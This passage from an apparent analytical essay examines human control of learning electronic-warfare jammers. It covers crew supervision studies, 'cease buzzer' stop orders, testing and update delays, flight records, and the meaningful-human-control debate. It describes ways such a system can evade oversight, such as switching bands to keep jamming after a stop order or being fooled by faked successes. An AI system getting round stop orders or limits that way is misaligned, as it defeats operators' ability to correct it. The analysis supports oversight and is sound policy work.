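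Hawley and colleagues (2005) connect such failures with a change in the crew's job. People who once operated the equipment now supervise it, and supervisors tend to lose track of what is happening and lose the skills they would need to take over. They wrote that specialists did not understand well what a supervisor of automated air defence does, or how to train one. Their report reviews research and experience without a comparison group, so it cannot show how many of the attacks a crew with more manual control would have prevented.

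The Patriot air defense system is the closest real case to a cognitive jammer. In both, the threats are fast, software identifies them, and the crew sees symbols on a screen instead of the threats themselves. In the preface to *Patriot Wars* (2017), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre recommends that the Pentagon draw on its decades of experience with automated systems as it adopts more autonomy.

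Supervising a jammer could be harder than supervising Patriot. When Patriot destroys a friendly aircraft, somebody investigates, and crews and engineers learn from the result. When a jammer disrupts a ferry's radar for ten seconds, the officer may never find out. Patriot's software also followed rules that its engineers had written, so an experienced crew could learn where it tended to go wrong. A jammer that learns may make different mistakes at the end of a flight than at the beginning. However, the officer can stop jamming the wrong target, which is not possible once a missile has hit.

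### Changing the goal in flight

An operator who changes the goal does not have to keep up with individual decisions. In the example where each decision takes 10 milliseconds, the system makes 200 under the old goal while the operator reacts, then follows the new goal. The difficulty is knowing which change will produce the result the operator wants, often with little time to think.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested people in roughly that position. They analysed results from 16 participants, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had five minutes to assign cruise missiles to missions. The missiles differed in warhead and guidance, and there were too few for every mission. Participants could match them by hand or ask the software for a plan, which always followed the strict rules but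 was usually not the best possible. In one of the two scenarios, new orders after three and a half minutes made the low-priority missions the most important and the high-priority ones the least, and participants had 90 seconds to plan again.

The odds of calling on the software were about twice as high in the scenario with new orders (margin of error 1.2 to 3.4 times). Plan quality did not differ significantly between the two scenarios. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to matter, or that the software made up for it. The best plan after the change came from a participant who accepted the software's solution as good enough and then improved it by reassigning a pair of missiles.

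Others did worse. Several said afterwards that they should have used the software once the orders changed, but had felt under too much pressure to think clearly. Some had refused to use it at all because they did not know how it worked, and the researchers thought the change hurt these participants most.

The sample is small and mostly civilian, and the training was probably too short, since participants did better in whichever scenario came second. The scenario also combined a new goal with a shorter deadline, so the results do not show which caused the difficulty. Still, participants who knew exactly what the new goal was had trouble acting on it in 90 seconds. An officer changing a jammer's priorities would have less work, because the system would draw up the new plan itself. But the officer would also have less chance to inspect the plan, because the jammer would start transmitting without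 waiting for approval, while the software in the experiment waited for the participant to accept its solution.

In *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Mullins and Fiore (2025) studied two teams of 14 trained soldiers. Each team drove and fought with crewed and robotic vehicles through ten simulated missions. In half of the missions, software alerted the soldiers when it might help to swap tasks or call a "play", a manoeuvre prepared in advance. Each squad's commander chose the plays, which resembles giving a system a goal and leaving the details to others.

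The researchers scored efficiency by subtracting reported workload from performance, after putting both on a common scale. The software raised the score by about half a standard deviation. The less familiar teammates improved more, from −0.70 to 0.00, while the other team improved from −0.27 to −0.07. Drivers and gunners benefited about equally, and commanders much less.

The result for commanders is the most relevant to jamming because they directed the work instead of doing it. It is also the weakest, since the experiment had only four commanders. Performance meant how quickly the team finished the mission, so the score did not measure whether the software led anyone into a bad decision. The software also only gave advice, while a jammer in autonomous mode takes action. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect that automation will relieve the people doing the detailed work more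 than the person responsible for the result.

A learning system adds a difficulty that neither experiment covers, because what it has learned depends on the goal it has been pursuing. For example, after 500 decisions, the jammer that has been splitting its power between radars A and B may have split it 490 times and put all of it on A only ten times. It would then have a good estimate of how well splitting works, but its estimate for putting all its power on A would rest on ten attempts. If nine of those worked, the true chance of success could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

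If the officer now makes A the priority, the system switches to the action it has hardly tried, so it may carry out even a clear order badly at first. Engineers could reduce the problem by having the system practise a range of goals on a simulator before the mission. They could also mark poorly tested actions on the display, so the officer knows when a change of goal relies on a guess.

### The "cease buzzer" order

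The military already has an order for stopping jamming, "cease buzzer". In a manual for tests and training in the United States and Canada, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2011) require everyone to shut down electronic attack immediately on hearing it. Those doing the jamming must listen to air traffic control and emergency frequencies throughout so they can hear the call. Controllers at the test range must also check the jammers for frequency drift.

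The caller should name the affected band and channel where possible, as in "CEASE BUZZER, E10, and FOX1", because a call without them could interrupt all electronic attack training within radio range. The U.S. Coast Guard describes the procedure as a way for authorised officials to halt a test quickly when it causes problems that planners did not expect. It is therefore meant for the mistakes that constraints miss.

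In tests that jam satellite navigation, getting the jammer turned off can take several steps. The pilot of an affected aircraft first has to notice the problem. According to *Buzzer beater*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the pilot should then check that the signal has failed and not the aircraft's own equipment, even though this takes time and adds to the workload. The pilot reports the problem to air traffic control with the phrase "stop buzzer", the controller passes the report on, and the military turns off the jammer.

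Any step in stopping the jamming can fail. AOPA's *GPS, ADS-B may be unavailable in Southeast during interference tests* reports that pilots in earlier tests declared emergencies but the jamming continued because controllers did not realise it was the cause. In AVweb's *GPS Jamming Tests Frustrate Pilots, Controllers*, some controllers complain that they were ordered to give pilots headings to fly instead of requesting a stop. The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control, said that controllers can stop the tests. One business jet made a wrong turn during such jamming and entered the restricted airspace of the White Sands Missile Range.

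These tests took place in peacetime, with advance notice to the aviation authorities and an agreed phrase for stopping them. In a war, the people a jammer harms by mistake may not know that anyone is jamming them, and a controller in a hostile country has no way to call the aircraft responsible. Friendly forces could call, but a jammer that picks its own frequencies might block the channel that carries the order to stop. The Prowler's jamming used to interfere with its own crew's radios. Planners can protect the order to stop by keeping one channel permanently off limits to the jammer.

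A "cease buzzer" call that names a band also works less well with a system that chooses its own bands. A human crew told to stop jamming one band would probably ask what the problem was. A cognitive system that lost the use of one band might look for another way to disrupt the same radar. If that radar belonged to an airport, the interference would then continue despite the call. The officer would need a second kind of stop order that bars the system from jamming a particular emitter on any frequency.

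Stopping all jamming is simpler than stopping part of it, but it also ends the protection that the jamming provides. An officer escorting a strike group knows that every hostile radar the jammer has been suppressing may recover within seconds. The officer could reasonably hesitate to stop everything because of an uncertain report of interference at an airport. An order to stop jamming a single emitter would be easier to give.

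The system also keeps what it has learned when the officer turns off the transmitter. If it has come to treat an airport's radar as hostile, it will still do so when the officer turns the transmitter back on. Engineers could let the officer restore the settings the system had at takeoff, but the system would then lose everything it had learned about real threats during the flight. Without that option, the officer has to keep the system away from that radar until someone on the ground can find out what it learned.

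## Control by testers, programmers and analysts

An officer who finds that the system has learned something wrong can do little about it in flight. People on the ground choose the waveforms the system starts with, train its software, decide whether it is ready, update it between flights and read its records afterwards. Most of them never fly missions, but they probably shape the system's behaviour more than the officer does.

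### Choices made before takeoff

The US Air Force gives much of this work to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which it set up in 2021 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. According to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025), the wing's staff develop waveforms by starting with the targets that matter most to the commander of US forces in a region and working out which waveforms would affect each one. They then test how badly each waveform disrupts its target. A waveform advances only if its effect reaches a minimum level, which the wing's commander, Colonel Larry Fenner, declined to disclose.

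A cognitive system that picks from stored waveforms would depend on the same staff. If they reject a waveform, the officer cannot restore it by changing the system's goals. A system that builds its own waveforms depends more on the people who prepare its training data. Haigh and Andrusenko, quoted by Vedula and colleagues, say that collecting and preparing data is 80% of the work in any machine-learning system. An engineer who leaves fishing boats' radars out of the data affects how the system will treat those boats, perhaps without realising it.

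Programmers also make choices that pilots may not know about. Some told Vedula and colleagues that when a proper fix to an aircraft's main software would take too long, they put a workaround in the mission data file to trick the system into responding as they wanted. Routine changes to the main software take up to two years, so a workaround can stay in place for a long time. A system that learned in flight during that time would learn partly from behaviour its programmers meant to be temporary.

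### Why learning weakens approval

Under the library method, an aircraft lands with the file that testers approved, but a system that learns may land with software that differs from the version they tested.

If testers run a jammer's software against 300 simulated emitters, picked at random from those it is likely to meet, and it makes no serious mistakes, they can be 95% confident that its rate of serious mistakes is below 1%. That holds only if the software and the mix of emitters stay the same. Both can change in flight, and after a few hundred updates the jammer is no longer running the software that was tested.

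Haigh argues that testers should validate the learning process instead of the finished model. They could take identical copies of a system, let each learn from a different sequence of signals, and evaluate all the resulting versions. Her lecture lists a dozen things to measure, including how much data the system needs and how well people can understand it. Three bear closely on control: the learning rate, the response to surprise and the system's ability to judge its own confidence.

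The learning rate is how quickly the system changes its behaviour in response to new examples. Suppose a jammer estimates that a countermeasure has a 20% chance of working, and after each attempt moves its estimate part of the way towards the result. If it moves halfway each time, two successes raise the estimate to 80%. If it moves a tenth of the way, reaching 80% takes 14 successes. The faster system exploits a good countermeasure sooner, but an enemy crew could fool it by faking two successes. Testers would have to decide how much risk of deception to accept in exchange for faster learning. Haigh lists stability next to the learning rate, presumably for this reason.

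Testers could measure how the system responds to surprise by leaving whole types of radar out of its training data. She considers surprise normal in this field, and warns that a rare radar mode may get the crew killed before the system has observed it more than once. A useful test would score the first few encounters separately, because an average over 100 encounters could hide failures in the first five.

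The third measure is whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy. If it gives 1,000 identifications a confidence of 95%, about 950 should be right. Suppose it correctly identifies 864 of 900 signals from familiar types of radar and 60 of 100 from unfamiliar types. Its overall accuracy is 92.4%, which is close to 95%, but its accuracy on unfamiliar radars is only 60%. A commander who has approved jamming at 95% confidence needs the figure for unfamiliar radars, because those are what a cognitive system is meant for. A system that passed this test could safely refer signals to the officer when its confidence fell.

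Haigh's proposal to train a deep neural network before the mission and retrain only its last layer in flight would also make testing easier. The earlier layers determine which features of a signal the software can pick out. They would not change in flight, so tests of them would remain valid. Testers could concentrate on changes to the last layer, which interprets those features and could still learn to treat a civil radar as hostile.

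### Signals that no test includes

Testers of the learning process have to invent surprise signals themselves or take them from radars they know, so an enemy can still invent signals they never thought of. The 300 trials above give some evidence of how the system would handle other emitters picked in the same way, but an enemy would look for a signal that makes it fail. If the system fails on one signal in a million, random testing will almost certainly miss that signal, and an enemy who finds it can transmit it every day.

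Testers can narrow the gap by acting as the enemy, with one team searching for signals that mislead the system while another tries to fix it. They will still miss some of these signals. Haigh and Andrusenko wrote in 2021 that traditional methods of checking software had "not yet caught up to the needs of learning-based AI", and Vedula and colleagues repeat the warning.

But the library method has the same gap, since it contains no response to a new signal. An untested countermeasure is probably better than none against a new radar that is guiding a missile at the aircraft, but probably worse than none against an airport radar. It therefore makes sense for testers to approve learning only where a mistake would do little harm, and to rely elsewhere on the parts that do not learn, such as a separate check that blocks forbidden frequencies.

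### Why updates take so long

If people could write and test a new response quickly enough, aircraft would have less need to learn in flight. In 2021, Vedula and colleagues studied how far the Air Force was from that speed, and they published the results in January 2023. They interviewed specialists, watched rehearsals of operations and traced the process from first recording a signal to loading a new file. They also examined four technologies that could speed it up and applied them to two invented scenarios, one in the Arctic and one involving air defences in Kaliningrad.

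The people responsible for each step were asked how long it took. The best case is an emergency update to a mission data file for a single radar or jammer.

| Step | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analyse the signal | Real time to 1 hour | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Study the emitter | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Write the new file | Within 1 week | 6 months | Never, for lack of intelligence |
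| Load the file | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

These estimates come from interviews, and nobody timed the work. The specialists also estimated that testing takes 9 to 24 months for an F-16. That probably refers to the aircraft's main software, because Vedula and colleagues say elsewhere that testing and certifying a mission data file takes hours.

The study found five obstacles. People do too many steps by hand. Security and safety checks are slow because a change to one function can mean retesting software across the aircraft. There are too few specialists and computers. Units have no regular way to report what they need. Restrictions on recording and sharing data keep it from people who could use it.

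Some of these obstacles are also forms of control. The study calls testing before release "absolutely necessary for safety and effectiveness", and cutting it would speed up updates by removing a check. The Air Force could, however, fix the shortage of computers without giving up any control.

Vedula and colleagues call for a response to the most advanced threats in seconds to minutes. The experts they interviewed said that automating the existing steps would make the work up to ten times faster, cutting some parts from months to days. Because that would still be too slow, the researchers recommend moving much of the work onto the aircraft.

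The study urges the Air Force to start several changes immediately. Programmers should package software in separate units so that they can update the jamming functions without retesting everything else. Aircraft need more computing power, and the service needs better rules for collecting and sharing data. The study also recommends letting aircraft receive new mission data files in flight. Both these updates and cognitive systems would need new test and certification rules. Even with immediate and continuous investment, the study expects cognitive systems only by about 2035.

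The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, had studied the same problem in 2016, surveying machine-learning algorithms and assessing what performance was realistic. According to C4ISRNet's *What is the difference between adaptive and cognitive electronic warfare* (2016), the board's chair, Werner Dahm, called cognitive electronic warfare the "Holy Grail" and the hardest kind to achieve. He thought simpler adaptive systems offered surprising benefits and could be achieved on the Air Force's timescale. His remarks suggest that he doubted the algorithms were ready, though he said the distinction between the two kinds was not one of the study's main findings.

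Vedula and colleagues were also cautious, placing cognitive systems in the middle of a nine-point maturity scale because nobody had yet fielded them and trained them on much real-world data. Machine learning has improved greatly in the years since both judgements, but better algorithms do not supply recordings of radars that an enemy has kept hidden, so the doubt about training data still applies. The adaptive systems that Dahm preferred also have an advantage for control, since people write their rules before the mission and testers can examine them.

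### The three-hour update

In September 2023 Colonel Josh Koslov, then commander of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, set a "moonshot" goal of taking in data from the battlefield, reprogramming the equipment and getting the update to the front line within three hours (Demarest, 2023, *Spectrum Warfare Wing's Koslov eyes fast retooling for 'wicked threats'*). Later reports describe the goal as applying only to priority threats.

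The wing tried this in an exercise called Rapid Raven in early 2024. Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven* reported that the wing could now update more than 30 Air Force systems within three hours. *US Air Force says it’s on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates* (Losey, 2024) reported a higher figure from Koslov in June 2024, with more than half of the wing's 70 systems updated in three hours or less. But *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes the phrase "near or underneath the deadline", so some of those systems may still have taken longer.

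Fenner took over that summer and dropped the target. He told DefenseScoop (*‘We can go faster’ on EW reprogramming*, 2024) that three hours was too slow, and that people who met a set number would think they had done enough. In September 2025 he said that the wing had halved the time for reprogramming waveforms in some cases, but did not give the earlier time. Weichel's *ACC command team gets inside look at Air Force’s EMSO wing* (2026), the wing's report of a visit by senior officers in March 2026, describes staff checking mission data files but gives no update time. The June 2024 claim therefore appears to be the latest public figure. The wing's own commander made it shortly after an exercise, and it does not cover how well the updated files worked.

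Three hours leaves little time for testing. The wing has tried a tool for this problem, the Mission Data Risk Matrix, at exercises including Red Flag 23-1. According to Aronson's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming*, programmers use it to balance speed against technical review and to tell commanders how much risk a new file carries. A commander could then accept a partly tested file because the threat is urgent. People still approve the response, but the decision moves from a tester to a commander, who knows what the mission needs but may not know, as the tester would, what the tests left out.

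Fast updates can replace onboard learning only if enemy radars change slowly enough. If a radar changes its waveform once a day and the new file reaches the aircraft three hours later, crews have a current response for 21 hours out of 24. If the radar changes every four hours, they have one for an hour in every four, and if it changes every three hours or less, each file is out of date when it arrives. Software-defined radars can change much faster, though a radar crew that has found a good waveform may have reasons to keep it.

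Sending the file to an aircraft already in the air saves the time it would take to land. Tinker Air Force Base's *AWACS demonstrates historic firsts, receives and processes in-air EW updates in minutes* describes a test in which an E-3G, which carries a large radar to watch for other aircraft, received and processed an update in minutes. That time doesn't include the work people did to prepare the update. The method also needs a data link, which an enemy can jam. Fenner expects adversaries to limit bandwidth in future wars, and has considered moving some of his staff closer to the fighting.

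He also wants software to take over some of their work. In late 2024 he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that his first priority was a tool to find unusual data when it reaches the reprogramming centre, but that he had not yet found a convincing one. He hopes eventually to analyse data and send back updates "at machine speed" with fewer people. The more this process is automated, the less a rapid update differs from learning on board. Staff at Eglin would have seconds to approve each file, much like an officer in the cockpit, though they would not be flying an aircraft at the same time.

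### Reading the records afterwards

Chris Rappa of BAE Systems told Aviation Today in 2018 that engineers could look inside a system that learns in flight and, "to an extent", ask why it made certain decisions. He said that if it was learning at the time, they might need to process its data after the flight to see what state it was in and what its memory held when it acted. He thought that logs and mission records would become more important as a result.

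Suppose a ferry's radar failed for ten seconds while a jammer was nearby. To explain the failure, an analyst would need the signal the jammer received, its software settings at that moment, its goals and constraints, the options it compared and the score it gave each one. The analyst could then rerun the decision, changing one thing at a time. If the jammer still attacks the ferry with the settings it had at takeoff, the fault was there before the flight; if it attacks only with the later settings, it learned the mistake during the flight.

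Haigh gives a petabyte (a million gigabytes) a minute as an example of the data such systems handle. No aircraft can save all of that, so engineers have to choose what to keep. The system's settings take much less space if only the last layer of its neural network changes. A last layer with 10,000 numbers of four bytes each takes up 40 kilobytes, so saving it every second through a three-hour flight would need about 430 megabytes. The signals are harder to store, but engineers can compromise by saving them in full only when the system jams something that is not in the threat library.

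Analysts can use records to correct the system. For example, they can find the misidentified ferry, add its radar to the training data and warn other units. They can also treat whatever an aircraft has learned as a proposed update, test it, and pass it to other aircraft or delete it. If the Air Force did this after every flight, no aircraft would carry an untested update for longer than one mission. However, useful discoveries would have to wait for the testers, who are already short of staff.

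Records can also help show whether a mistake came from the training data, the goal, a missing constraint or an officer who ignored a warning. This evidence can help decide who is responsible, although it does not settle the question. For the records to count as evidence, engineers have to protect them from later changes, and someone outside the unit or company under investigation should be able to read them.

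Reviewing the records after a flight doesn't help the aircrew while the jammer is working, or restore the ferry's radar. If the aircraft is shot down, its records may be lost with it. The records also repeat the system's mistakes, as the cockpit display does. An analyst reading thousands of records of successful attacks on hostile radars has no reason to stop at the one that was really on a ferry. To find the mistake, the ferry's crew would have to report when and where its radar failed, and somebody would have to match the report to the flight.

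Vedula and colleagues found that some aircraft had no equipment to record signal data or no space to store it. For others, the manufacturer's contract limited who could use the data, or secrecy rules kept it from people elsewhere in the Air Force. Since the Air Force's own analysts cannot always see the records, a ferry company or a foreign aviation authority has little chance of doing so.

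## Is this real control? The arguments

Commanders, planners, programmers, testers and officers all influence a cognitive jammer, but none picks the countermeasure it uses against an unfamiliar radar. Whether they still control the jammer depends on what control requires. Lawyers, diplomats and philosophers have debated this question for more than a decade, mostly about lethal weapons.

### What the standard requires

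The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group, which used it in a 2013 report on the UK's policy towards autonomous weapons. The group wanted the people behind an attack to have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, to start the attack with a deliberate action, and to answer for the outcome. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, describe the phrase as a watchword that spread across the whole range of opinion, but the people who used it did not agree on its meaning. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control set a much higher standard, requiring a commander to have full awareness of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly.

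In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) considered that standard unrealistic, because soldiers have attacked places they could not fully observe, with projectiles they could not recall, since at least the invention of the catapult. Starting from weapons that armies already use without controversy, they proposed three components of meaningful human control. Operators make informed, conscious decisions to use the weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that its use is lawful. Good design, testing and training make their control effective.

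One example used in this debate to show what falls short of real control is a person in a room who presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light comes on. A human fires every shot, but a wire from the light to the weapon would do the same job. This is nominal control, in which a human has a formal role but makes no real difference to what the system does.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the idea a philosophical basis in a theory of when people are responsible for their actions. On this theory, someone acting under a powerful drug or a phobia causes what they do but lacks the control needed for responsibility, because even strong reasons to act differently would not change their behaviour. They apply this theory to machines and set two conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

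Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is whether the jammer would leave the radar alone if it belonged to a ferry, and whether it would stop if the commander no longer cared about that radar. An image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies fails this test because it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. A jammer could fail in the same way if it recognised hostile radars by some feature that only happened to go with them in the training data. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system responds perfectly, so somebody has to set a reasonable threshold of reliability.

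Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The link can be to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If the programmers know the system's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system, nobody satisfies the condition.

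That person need not be the operator. Ekelhof, who drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 people involved in military targeting, thinks the debate concentrates too much on the operator and the moment of firing. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an article on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law blog, Ekelhof describes control as spread over the people who set objectives, approve targets, estimate damage and impose restrictions. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Ekelhof develops the same argument and complains that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice.

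Heather Roff, who helped to develop the concept of meaningful human control, agrees that it never meant physical control of a weapon. Writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she treats human control as the whole set of structures people create to manage the conduct of war. Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* likewise extends the question to the developers who built a system and the planner who authorised its use in a region. Davidovic's 2026 work on agents built on language models makes this wide view harder to rely on. An agent that reinterprets the commander's intent as it goes along may pursue something that nobody in the structures around it wanted, even if those structures are sound.

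All these accounts deal mainly with weapons that kill, though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also apply theirs to self-driving cars. Jamming seldom injures anyone directly, and the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons exempts some electronic attacks against equipment from the senior review it requires for new kinds of autonomous weapons. A lower standard for jamming can be reasonable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect the responsiveness a system needs to vary with its setting. For example, a robot in a hospital should react more readily to a user's distress than one in a shop. By the same reasoning, a jammer near a busy airport has to respond to more kinds of reasons than one over open sea.

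### The argument that control is real

Commanders have always delegated. Ekelhof's example is an F-16 pilot who has to bomb a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night with satellite-guided bombs. Intelligence staff, lawyers and the commander approved the target before takeoff. The pilot flies within range of the compound and releases the bombs when the computer suggests, probably without ever seeing the target. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or assess whether the attack is lawful. Ekelhof concludes that the useful question is whether the military organisation controls the decision. If it does in this case, a commander who sets goals and limits for a jammer seems to be delegating in an ordinary way.

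One weakness of the comparison is that somebody examined that particular compound, but nobody has examined the unfamiliar radar or the countermeasure the system will invent for it. A decision divided among ten people stays under human control only if those people together make every part of it.

Missile defences are a closer precedent. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with systems that can shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without a person approving each shot. They regard these systems as under human control because people set the rules of engagement, decide when to switch the systems on, and monitor them so that they can switch them off. A cognitive jammer that protects its own aircraft works in much the same way, except that it learns during operation and the missile defences do not.

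The air defence precedent may also be weaker than it seems. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems that looks closely at four involved in failures, argues that military practice has gradually made a reduced role for the operator seem acceptable and "appropriate", a norm that no policymaker stated. If so, the long service of these systems is much better evidence that armed forces tolerate them than that operators control them.

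Roorda (2015), in *NATO's targeting process*, defends control by preparation more directly, arguing that the alliance's procedures for choosing targets and weapons can secure control before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that nobody has to be present at the moment of attack, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to weigh before using an autonomous weapon. These considerations include whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators have trained. For a cognitive jammer, the general would also have to consider what it has learned since its last test. A general could follow the procedure and sign the order without understanding all this.

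Supporters of intent-level supervision can also point out that the goals and limits people set change what the system does. An officer who raises the priority of one radar can move all the jamming onto it, and a separate frequency check keeps the jammer out of a forbidden band whatever it learns. An operator who presses a button when a light comes on has no comparable influence.

A sceptic can reply that influence is not enough for control. Someone who turns a wheel that sometimes steers left and sometimes right changes the ship's course without steering it. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to change in line with the person's reasons. Limits on frequency, time and power come close to meeting this requirement. Goals meet it less well, because a small change in a weight may leave a different radar unjammed. Rules about whom the system may jam meet it least well, because they depend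 on the system's own identification.

Speed is the most practical argument against requiring an officer to approve every adjustment, since a missile would arrive before the jamming worked. Haigh told a conference that unfamiliar emitters "can be lethal in sub-minute time frames", according to Shephard's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial*. She also thought too many people were inclined to rule out AI decisions in the field, though she defines machine learning broadly enough to include the Kalman filter, a common estimation algorithm.

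That is a good reason not to require approval for every adjustment, but it doesn't make the alternative a form of control. A surgeon may be right to operate on an unconscious patient without waiting for consent, but the patient still hasn't consented. Similarly, the need for speed could justify jamming that nobody controls. The argument also omits the options in between. Most of a minute can be enough for one yes-or-no decision about a new emitter, but not for hundreds of decisions about waveforms. DARPA required ARC to support a human-in-the-loop mode, so it evidently thought approval could work in some circumstances.

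### How much a jamming mistake costs

If Tilghman is right that jamming mistakes do little harm, these concerns are less pressing. He told AFCEA that electronic warfare was an excellent place to develop AI because "we're not asking AI to control a lethal system". If such mistakes also last only moments, even weak control may be enough.

Reports from Ukraine in 2026 suggest a risk to the jamming side that he left out. In March, Ken Miller, who presents From the Crows' Nest, described a report that Ukrainian drones had used Russian jamming signals to home in on a Russian command centre. JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), a written summary of the episode, also mentions Ukrainian forces using the signals to target command centres. Miller was passing on reports and gave no numbers. Neither account suggests that the Russian jammers were cognitive or that they were transmitting by mistake. The reports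 are still plausible, because any transmitter can give away its position.

Switching off a jammer does not undo the harm of revealing its position. If it attacks a harmless radar for five seconds, the radar recovers, but the enemy keeps whatever it worked out about where the jammer is. That could be fatal for a command post, which cannot move quickly. An aircraft flying at 900 km/h is 2.5 km away ten seconds later, so its old position soon loses its value, but a missile that homes on the signal could still follow it for as long as the jamming lasts.

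Transmitting may endanger people who had no part in the decision to transmit. If the objective function rewards disrupting radars but has no penalty for revealing a position, the system will choose when to transmit without accounting for the risk of exposing nearby troops. Planners can address much of this risk with limits the system can follow without identifying anyone, such as a cap on how long it transmits from one place or a ban on jamming close to a headquarters.

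A non-lethal system can also contribute to deaths. Miller mentioned that the United States had lost aircraft in its operation against Iran, some of them to friendly fire, and that there were possible effects on targeting and satellite navigation. He did not attribute the losses to jamming and expected it to take some time to get a clear picture. But a jammer that blocked the signals friendly forces use to recognise each other could help cause a friendly-fire loss. Tilghman's premise is strongest for an aircraft that jams briefly, far from civil traffic and friendly units, and weak for a ground jammer beside a headquarters.

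### The argument that control is nominal

Critics can point out that an officer cannot foresee a countermeasure that the system invents in flight. Supporters can answer that people control many things they cannot predict in detail. Horowitz and Scharre require operators to understand how a weapon will behave in certain conditions and what its limitations are, which is much less than knowing each action in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person is still responsible for the result because they knowingly chose a random method.

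Someone who tosses a coin, though, knows both possible outcomes and has accepted them. Nobody can accept a set of outcomes without some idea of what they are. Limits on a new waveform's bandwidth, power and duration help, but they do not determine which radars the system will use it against, and for a civil radar, being targeted matters more than which waveform is used. The critics' argument is therefore stronger about targets than about techniques.

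The officer also has no independent view of what the system is doing, but this is accepted in other cases. The F-16 pilot relies on instruments and on other people's checks, and a fighter pilot firing at an aircraft beyond visual range sees the target only through sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre accept the beyond-visual-range shot as meaningful control, because the pilot combines the sensor data with other knowledge about the weapon, the possible targets and the situation.

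After an air strike, Ekelhof points out, other sources can supplement the pilot's report with more evidence of the damage. But a jamming officer gets most of the evidence from the jamming system itself, and so has little else to check it against.

The armed forces could give the officer some of the missing information by sharing what other aircraft and ground stations observe. Haigh told From the Crows' Nest that boxers can see at once whether a punch has landed, while forces fighting in the spectrum do not observe enough to understand the whole picture. According to JED, she said that the United States had largely failed to adopt CESMO, a NATO standard for sharing observations of the spectrum in real time, and that "the permissions to share are more difficult than the technology to share". If she is right, the officer's poor view is due in good part to rules that people could change. Shared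 observations would still seldom show whether a radar belonged to a ferry, unless somebody in the network already knew.

Critics add that the officer cannot stop the system in time. Horowitz and Scharre would not regard that as decisive, since armies accept many weapons that nobody can recall after launch, and the officer can at least end the jamming. But a person chooses the one target of a thrown rock, while a jammer keeps choosing new targets until somebody switches it off. Horowitz and Scharre share this concern about autonomous weapons, which could in theory attack many wrong targets after a single failure. A late stop matters much less if the system has to pause by itself after briefly jamming any unlisted emitter.

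Even an officer with little control may get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a complex automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, public attention turned to the safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The driver faced possible criminal charges.

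One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error. A presidential commission also found systemic problems, but it stressed human failures more than equipment failures. An officer who leaves a jammer running because the display wrongly shows successful attacks on a hostile radar would be in a similar position.

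Even when blame is unfair, someone may have had control. At Three Mile Island, managers had put up with trouble from the clogged pipe for weeks, and designers had decided what the control room would show. Both groups had more control than the operators but received less of the early blame. Horowitz and Scharre want each person to be responsible for their own actions, so whoever picks a target answers for that choice and whoever releases the weapon answers for releasing it. With a jammer, the engineer would answer for the training data, the planner for a missing constraint, the commander for the confidence threshold, and the officer for how they used the information they had.

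Investigators can divide responsibility among the people involved only if they can reconstruct what each one knew and did. The records of a jamming mission are often incomplete, and secrecy keeps outsiders from reading them. It is much easier to identify the officer than the person who left fishing boats out of a training set. Saving the right records therefore protects operators as well as the public.

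Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also give operators a duty to check before the mission whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. For example, an officer who knows that the route passes an airport should find out whether there is a way to stop jamming a single radar. Designers have a matching duty to make such checks possible. If the officer asks and gets a wrong answer, the responsibility moves to whoever gave it.

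### Four cases

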